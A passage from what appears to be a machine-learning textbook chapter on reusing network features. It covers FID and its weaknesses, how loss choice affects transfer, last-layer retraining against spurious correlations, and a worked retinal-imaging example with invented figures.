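Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies more on memorised patterns than on abstract understanding. They describe the drop from standard chess to Chess960 as 10–20%, but in their detailed results it ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and averages 7.6. The drop could also come from the probe, which, like the transformer, was trained on standard positions. The probe may have relied on patterns that accompany a concept in standard chess but not in Chess960, even if the transformer represented the concept equally well in both. Training the probes on Chess960 avoids this problem but leaves only 40 positions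 per concept, which may explain why two of the three did even worse.

Accuracy also fell with depth, from 70–85% in the early layers to 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. The researchers call the later representations "alien", but low accuracy shows only that these probes could no longer detect the human concepts well, not that non-human concepts had replaced them. The later layers may have kept just what the transformer needed to choose a move, as the decline of some concepts in AlphaZero suggests. Unlike McGrath and colleagues, Lomasov and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained network, so it is also unclear how much of the early layers' accuracy came from training rather than from the board description itself.

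## Choosing and testing features for a new use

Schut and colleagues used the features of a network that had learned from other games to judge human chess games. Developers of image generators have done something similar since 2017, when Heusel and colleagues introduced the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID). It compares generated images with real ones using the features of Inception-V3, a classifier trained to name the objects in ImageNet images. People usually read a lower FID as a sign of more realistic images, although Inception-V3 was not trained to judge realism.

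### Judging images with a classifier's features

To compute FID, researchers run the network on a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones, typically 50,000 of each. They take the 2,048 features from the last layer before the head, and calculate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of each set:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^(1/2))

Here r stands for real, g for generated, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the features are uncorrelated in both sets, each feature adds the squared difference between its means in the two sets and the squared difference between its standard deviations.

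Suppose a generator gets every shape right but every colour wrong, so that its colour values average 5 instead of 0. If the toy encoder passes colour at a gain of 0.1, the distance is (0.1 × 5)² = 0.25, the same as for a generator whose shape values are off by only 0.5. If the encoder doesn't pass colour at all, the distance is 0.

In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) mapped which parts of a generated portrait most influence FID. They computed the statistics for 49,999 generated images, added one more, and traced how much each region of that image affected FID. The most influential regions were typically outside the face, on objects such as seat belts. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so a portrait activates features for the other things in the picture.

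They then tried to lower FID without improving the generator. First they classified the real faces with Inception-V3 and chose generated faces so that each ImageNet class was the top prediction equally often in both sets. In a stronger version, they sampled 50,000 images from 250,000 candidates, with probabilities chosen to minimize FID. The table shows the Fréchet distance in four feature spaces. The scales differ, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

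| How they chose the generated faces | Inception-V3 (FID) | ResNet-50 | SwAV | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.30 | 6.11 | 1.42 | 2.76 |
| Matching the top ImageNet classes | 4.70 | 5.59 | 1.41 | 2.74 |
| Minimising FID | 1.78 | 3.85 | 1.24 | 2.64 |

Matching the classes lowered FID by 11%, but lowered the same distance computed with CLIP features by less than 1%. With ResNet-50 features, the distance fell almost as much as FID because ResNet-50, like FID's Inception network, was trained on ImageNet's labels. SwAV was trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, and CLIP was not trained on ImageNet at all. The chosen faces did not look clearly better even though FID fell by two thirds, which should be a visible improvement.

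When Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared two generators with about the same FID, the one whose faces had fewer distortions scored much better on the CLIP version, which suggests that the CLIP version is not just less sensitive to everything. They still consider FID dependable for monitoring a single training run. It is riskier for comparing different kinds of generator, especially if one of them used an ImageNet classifier during training. They recommend checking any improvement with features from a network that was not trained on ImageNet.

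### What has supplemented FID

In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 people to judge whether individual images were real or generated. The generated images came from 41 generators. Diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four datasets, yet FID often ranked older kinds of generator above them. Using DINOv2 features in the same formula removed most of this disagreement with human judgments.

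No single measure has replaced FID since then. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) reports both FID and a DINOv2 version of it. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) uses DINOv2 for most of its measures and keeps FID for comparison with earlier work.

FID has also stopped distinguishing the best generators' images from real photographs. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured an FID of 1.68 between ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and its training photographs. They then trained generators to minimise FID directly and reached 0.72, so by this measure the generated images were closer to the training photographs than the validation photographs were. But when people compared images in pairs, they still preferred real photographs to images from the strongest generator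 tested, which had an FID of 0.77.

The same study shows what each feature space misses by fine-tuning one generator several times, each time minimising the Fréchet distance in a different space, and measuring every result in all the spaces. Each distance was divided by that of the validation photographs, so a score of 1 means the generated images are as close to the training photographs as other real photographs are. MAE is a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images, and SigLIP, like CLIP, learned to match images with text.

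| Minimised distance | Inception-V3 | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 1.98 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 |
| Inception-V3 | 0.48 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 |
| MAE | 3.83 | 5.30 | 1.11 | 14.44 | 13.19 |
| SigLIP | 4.60 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 |

One generator scores better than real images in Inception-V3's features, but in SigLIP's features it is 26 times as far from the training photographs as real images are. DINOv2's features also miss some differences, since minimising distance in them left the MAE score at 10.88. *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a different training method. A generator trained to match Inception-like features did worse than most alternatives on nearly every measure based on CLIP or DINOv2.

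Yang and colleagues therefore propose averaging the scores over six networks. The average still depends on which networks are included. For the original generator, SigLIP and CLIP contribute about two thirds of the total, so networks trained on images paired with text largely determine the result. *AdvFD* (2026) adopts this average but adds a second over only DINOv2, CLIP and the classifier ConvNeXt.

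### What the newer features ignore

Stein and colleagues made the same kind of heatmap as Kynkäänniemi and colleagues for several networks. CLIP's features depended mostly on a few main objects, perhaps because captions seldom describe texture or fine detail. MAE's features depended on textures and shapes throughout the image and less on what the main object was. DINOv2's features covered both the objects and the overall structure, which is why Stein and colleagues prefer it. These heatmaps show which parts of an image affect the features, but not which properties of those parts matter.

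Kabra and Balakrishnan (2023), in *F?D*, tested this more directly. They generated 1,427 faces and made copies that differed in a single attribute, such as a hat, skin tone or wrinkles. They measured how much the Fréchet distance between two sets of faces rose as the sets differed more in that attribute. In Inception-V3's features, hats had a large effect, while wrinkles and frowns had little. SwAV's features also overemphasised hats and hardly responded when the eyes were blurred. SwAV uses no labels, so the photographs a network learns from matter as well as its target.

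The choice of features also changed which generator scored better. StyleGAN2 scored better than a diffusion model in five of the six feature spaces that Kabra and Balakrishnan tried. In the sixth, whose features were trained to recognise individual people, StyleGAN2 did much worse, with a distance of 17.8 against the diffusion model's 6.9. Someone generating faces to test a face recognition system would have picked the wrong model by relying on the other five.

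Even a score that responds to a real difference may not measure quality. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) split the distance into contributions from separate directions in feature space. They compared images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 with COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. Running the generator for more steps per image improved a score designed to predict human preferences but made FID worse. About two thirds of the increase in FID came from one direction, which ran from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of a single subject. With more steps, the generated images became simpler and so less like COCO's. The direction that contributed most in DINOv2's features had a similar meaning, so switching to that network would not have removed the effect.

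Other problems come from the formula. It uses only means and covariances, so it gives a distance of 0 for any two sets that share them. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Fault in Our Metrics*, illustrate this with the corners of two different pentagons. They also show that FID depends on the number of images. When they treated random ImageNet training photographs as generated images, FID was 4.13 for 10,000 photographs and 0.85 for 50,000.

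Vashist and colleagues suggest reporting two average distances instead: from each generated image to the nearest real one, which measures realism, and from each real image to the nearest generated one, which measures variety. Two generators with similar FIDs of 2.09 and 1.92 had realism distances of 76.2 and 58.0. The two averages separate faults that FID combines, and each can be traced back to individual images. But a generator that copied its training photographs would get a perfect realism score. The distances are also computed from DINOv2 features, so they cannot reflect anything that DINOv2 leaves out. *GPIC* (2026) reports that eight versions of DINOv2 gave different distances but ranked generators in broadly similar order.

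### Why a better loss can give worse features

High accuracy on the original task does not reliably show which features will work well for a new classification task. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine different losses. They then froze the features and trained linear classifiers on them for eight other datasets. The table shows results for four of the losses and one of these datasets, photographs of cars sorted by model. Accuracies are in percent.

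| Loss | ImageNet | Class separation | Cars, frozen features | Cars, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 77.0 | 0.349 | 60.3 | 91.3 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 0.420 | 54.8 | 91.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 0.641 | 36.7 | 91.3 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 0.845 | 15.3 | 91.4 |

Label smoothing trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident. Cosine softmax scores each class by the angle between the features and that class's weights. Cosine softmax raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 percentage points but lowered accuracy on cars by 23.6 points.

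*Class separation* accounts for much of this. It is

R² = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance overall)

where distance means cosine distance. The value would be 1 under complete neural collapse. ImageNet's labels don't require a network to distinguish most models of car, so a loss that pulls each class together removes the differences that the new task needs.

Someone who tunes a network for its original task may not notice that its features have become less useful for other tasks. When Kornblith and colleagues raised the temperature setting in cosine softmax from 0.04 to 0.08, ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 77.6%, but class separation rose from 0.562 to 0.770 and accuracy on cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%.

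Strong separation is useful when the new task has the same classes as the old one. On a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 of which are also ImageNet classes, label smoothing did slightly better than ordinary cross-entropy. Kornblith and colleagues describe the well-separated features as "overfit" to the original classes rather than to the original images.

Weight decay can also make features less useful for a new task. Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and fitted a linear classifier for CIFAR-100 to its features. Removing weight decay lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.9% to 91.4% but raised it on CIFAR-100 from 29.2% to 49.7%. We would expect this from the toy encoder, since weight decay shrinks any weight that doesn't help reduce the loss.

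### Retraining only the head

Sometimes the features are good enough and only the head needs to change. In the earlier example where shape and colour both predicted the label, the features were (shape, 3·colour) and training gave them weights of 0.1 and 0.3. For an object whose colour contradicts its shape, the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which is wrong. If we keep the encoder and retrain the head on examples where colour is unrelated to the label, the weights become 1 and 0 and the output is correct.

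Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network normally on bird images in which 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. They then discarded its head and fitted a new one on a small set in which birds and backgrounds were unrelated. They judged the result by its accuracy on whichever group it classified least accurately, such as waterbirds over land.

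| Task | Misleading cue | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| How two sentences relate | Words such as "no" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | Groups mentioned | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

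The average falls because it weights groups by how common they were in training, where the misleading cue usually gave the right answer.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested a question that Shah and colleagues' experiments had left open: whether a network that uses only the digit in an image still represents the photograph of a car or truck below it. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a probe could identify the vehicle almost as well as a network trained without the digits. When the digit always matched, the probe did much worse on vehicles, although it still worked well when the lower half showed a second digit or an item of clothing. The bird network had also started from ImageNet weights, which already provided features for birds.

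A new head can only reweight the features the encoder provides. When shape and texture conflict in an image, ImageNet networks tend to classify it by texture. A normal ResNet-50 followed shape on 21.4% of such images. Fitting a new head to images without useful texture raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

Retraining the last layer is also less reliable on medical images. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested it on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases had coloured patches stuck to the skin, but none of the malignant ones did. To balance the retraining data, they pasted patches into malignant images.

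| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, real patch | 100% | 95.8% |

The new head missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. Le and colleagues found features that responded to the patch when one was present and to the lesion otherwise. A head cannot separate two properties that share a feature unless other features distinguish them. Oddly, both classes were also easier to classify with a patch than without one. The new head may have learned to distinguish pasted patches from real ones, which would be another misleading cue.

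### Joining features from several training runs

Two runs of the same training procedure can learn different features that predict the target equally well. If shape and colour each determine the label, one toy network might keep only shape and another only colour. Combining their features doesn't improve predictions on the training data, because either property is enough. But it helps on a new task that needs the property one network dropped.

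Zhang and Bottou tested this by training ResNet-50 on ImageNet ten times with different random seeds. They combined the features from all ten networks into one list and fitted a linear classifier to it. The table also shows networks trained in a single run, some of them much larger. Accuracies are in percent.

| Features | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 75.6 | 37.9 |
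| One much wider ResNet-50 | 375 | 78.5 | 38.7 |
| Four ResNet-50s trained together | 94 | 75.6 | 41.9 |
| Four ResNet-50s trained separately | 94 | 78.2 | 46.6 |
| Ten ResNet-50s trained separately | 235 | 78.4 | 49.7 |

Size does not explain the gain, since the widest network had more parameters than all ten separate ones combined and did far worse on iNaturalist. When four networks were trained together as one, a single member accounted for most of the performance. Zhang and Bottou conclude that training does not encourage a network to collect features that don't improve its performance on the training target, and may even discard them along the way. In tests with only a few examples of each new class, joining features from five points in one training run worked about as well as joining features from five separate runs.

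Joining features from several training runs also improved accuracy on data from a new hospital. A network learned to detect tumours in tissue slides from three hospitals and was tested on slides from another. Single runs averaged 66.6% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. Joining the features from 20 runs raised accuracy to 76.5% and reduced the standard deviation to 0.5 points.

The method multiplies the compute needed for every prediction, and it cannot recover a property that is missing from every run's features. Ten ResNet-50s produce 20,480 features, which may also make novelty scores worse, as adding noise features did in the toy example.

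### Freezing, fine-tuning or using an earlier layer

These results suggest what an engineer keeps and risks losing with each way of reusing a network:

| Choice | What it preserves | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the last layer | Differences the original target rewarded, and whatever else survived training | Differences within the original classes |
| Freeze an earlier layer | More detail about the input, less shaped by the original target | Complicated properties that only later layers make easy to read |
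| Fine-tune the network | What the new target needs | Whatever neither the new target nor the training settings protect |
| Fine-tune several networks, then join them | More of the differences between runs | Whatever all of the runs lose |

An earlier layer is worth trying because the choice of loss mostly affects the later layers of a network. Kornblith and colleagues compared networks trained with different losses and found that the features were similar until about the last third of the layers. This also explains why fine-tuning, which changes those later layers most, removed the gap on cars. A gap remained on photographs of scenes, where the cosine softmax network reached 56.9% after fine-tuning, compared with 63.4% for ordinary cross-entropy.

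Fine-tuning is usually the best choice if the features will be used only for the new target. It is less suitable when the features must also reveal unfamiliar inputs, because it can weaken the response to other kinds of image, as the domain filtering results showed. Zhang and Bottou found that fine-tuning their joined networks as a single network worked poorly, which they attribute to the same loss of variety. Fine-tuning each network separately, then freezing them all and fitting one classifier to the joined features, worked much better.

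### A test sequence

No choice in the table is right for every use, so it is worth testing the features before relying on them. The following order puts the cheap tests first:

1. **Name the property that matters.** Say what the features must respond to and what they should ignore, and collect labelled examples in which the two are unrelated.
2. **Check that it is decodable.** Fit a linear probe and test it on people, places or objects that it has not seen. A failure means that a linear head on these features will also fail.
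3. **Compare the result.** Fit the same probe to the raw inputs and to an untrained copy of the network as controls. Then fit it to a second network trained for a different target, to see whether better features are available.
4. **Hold out whole classes.** To test a novelty score, remove one class at a time from the training data, the reference set and any examples used to choose settings. A random split would leave examples of every class on both sides.
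5. **Intervene before claiming use.** Change the property in the input, or its encoding in the features, and see whether the prediction changes. Make a control change of similar size too.

### The sequence applied to an archive of eye photographs

Suppose engineers at an eye hospital have an archive of retinal photographs from two cameras, A and B, and a network trained to grade diabetic eye disease. They want to use the network's features to find other conditions, starting with glaucoma. All measurements in this example are invented.

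Glaucoma often enlarges the "cup", a pale hollow in the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The features must respond to the size of the cup, and the engineers' tool should ignore the camera. Doctors label 400 photographs, half with an enlarged cup and half without, using both cameras equally for each group. The engineers set aside 100 photographs of each kind for testing and keep each patient's photographs together. They then fit linear probes and get these AUROCs:

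| Features | Enlarged cup | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, reduced in size | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Untrained copy of the grading network | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Grading network, last layer | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Grading network, middle layer | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DINOv2 | 0.88 | 0.99 |

With 100 test photographs of each kind, an AUROC of 0.74 has a standard error of about 0.035, so the last layer's lead of 0.06 over the untrained copy could be chance. The middle layer's lead of 0.16 is much more convincing and suggests that the later layers made the cup harder to read because grading diabetic disease does not require it. The engineers choose DINOv2, but because they picked the best of five results, they confirm its score on photographs from new patients.

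Next, the engineers test a nearest-neighbour novelty score on the DINOv2 features. They remove one labelled condition at a time from the reference set and check whether the score ranks it as new. The AUROC is 0.93 for large bleeds but only 0.57 for glaucoma. The cup can be decoded from these features, but the nearest-neighbour distance gives it too little weight. The score could help find conditions that change much of the image, but for glaucoma the engineers need a classifier trained on labels.

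They also remove every photograph taken with camera B from the reference set. The detector then flags 46% of healthy eyes photographed with that camera, instead of the intended 5%. If the hospital buys a third camera, they will have to add its photographs to the reference set before they can trust the flags.

The engineers now fit a linear glaucoma classifier using all the labels in the archive. Most of the glaucoma cases came from a specialist clinic that uses camera B. To find out what the classifier relies on, they edit 100 of that clinic's glaucoma photographs and record the average probability of glaucoma it predicts. They then fit a new head on photographs in which camera and diagnosis are unrelated, and repeat the test.

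| Edit | First head | New head |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Replace the disc with one that has a normal cup | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Replace an equally large area elsewhere | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Match the colours to camera A | 0.55 | 0.78 |

The first head used the cup, but also the camera's colours. Replacing an area elsewhere had almost no effect, so editing alone does not explain the fall after replacing the disc. The colours hardly affect the new head, although a probe could still identify the camera from the unchanged DINOv2 features.

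Finally, the engineers check accuracy for each combination of camera and diagnosis, because retraining the head on skin lesions had caused more false alarms for one group. If the classifier's accuracy on healthy eyes photographed with camera A fell from 95% to 85%, the hospital would refer three times as many of those patients to a specialist. It would have to weigh the extra visits against the glaucoma cases that the first head missed.
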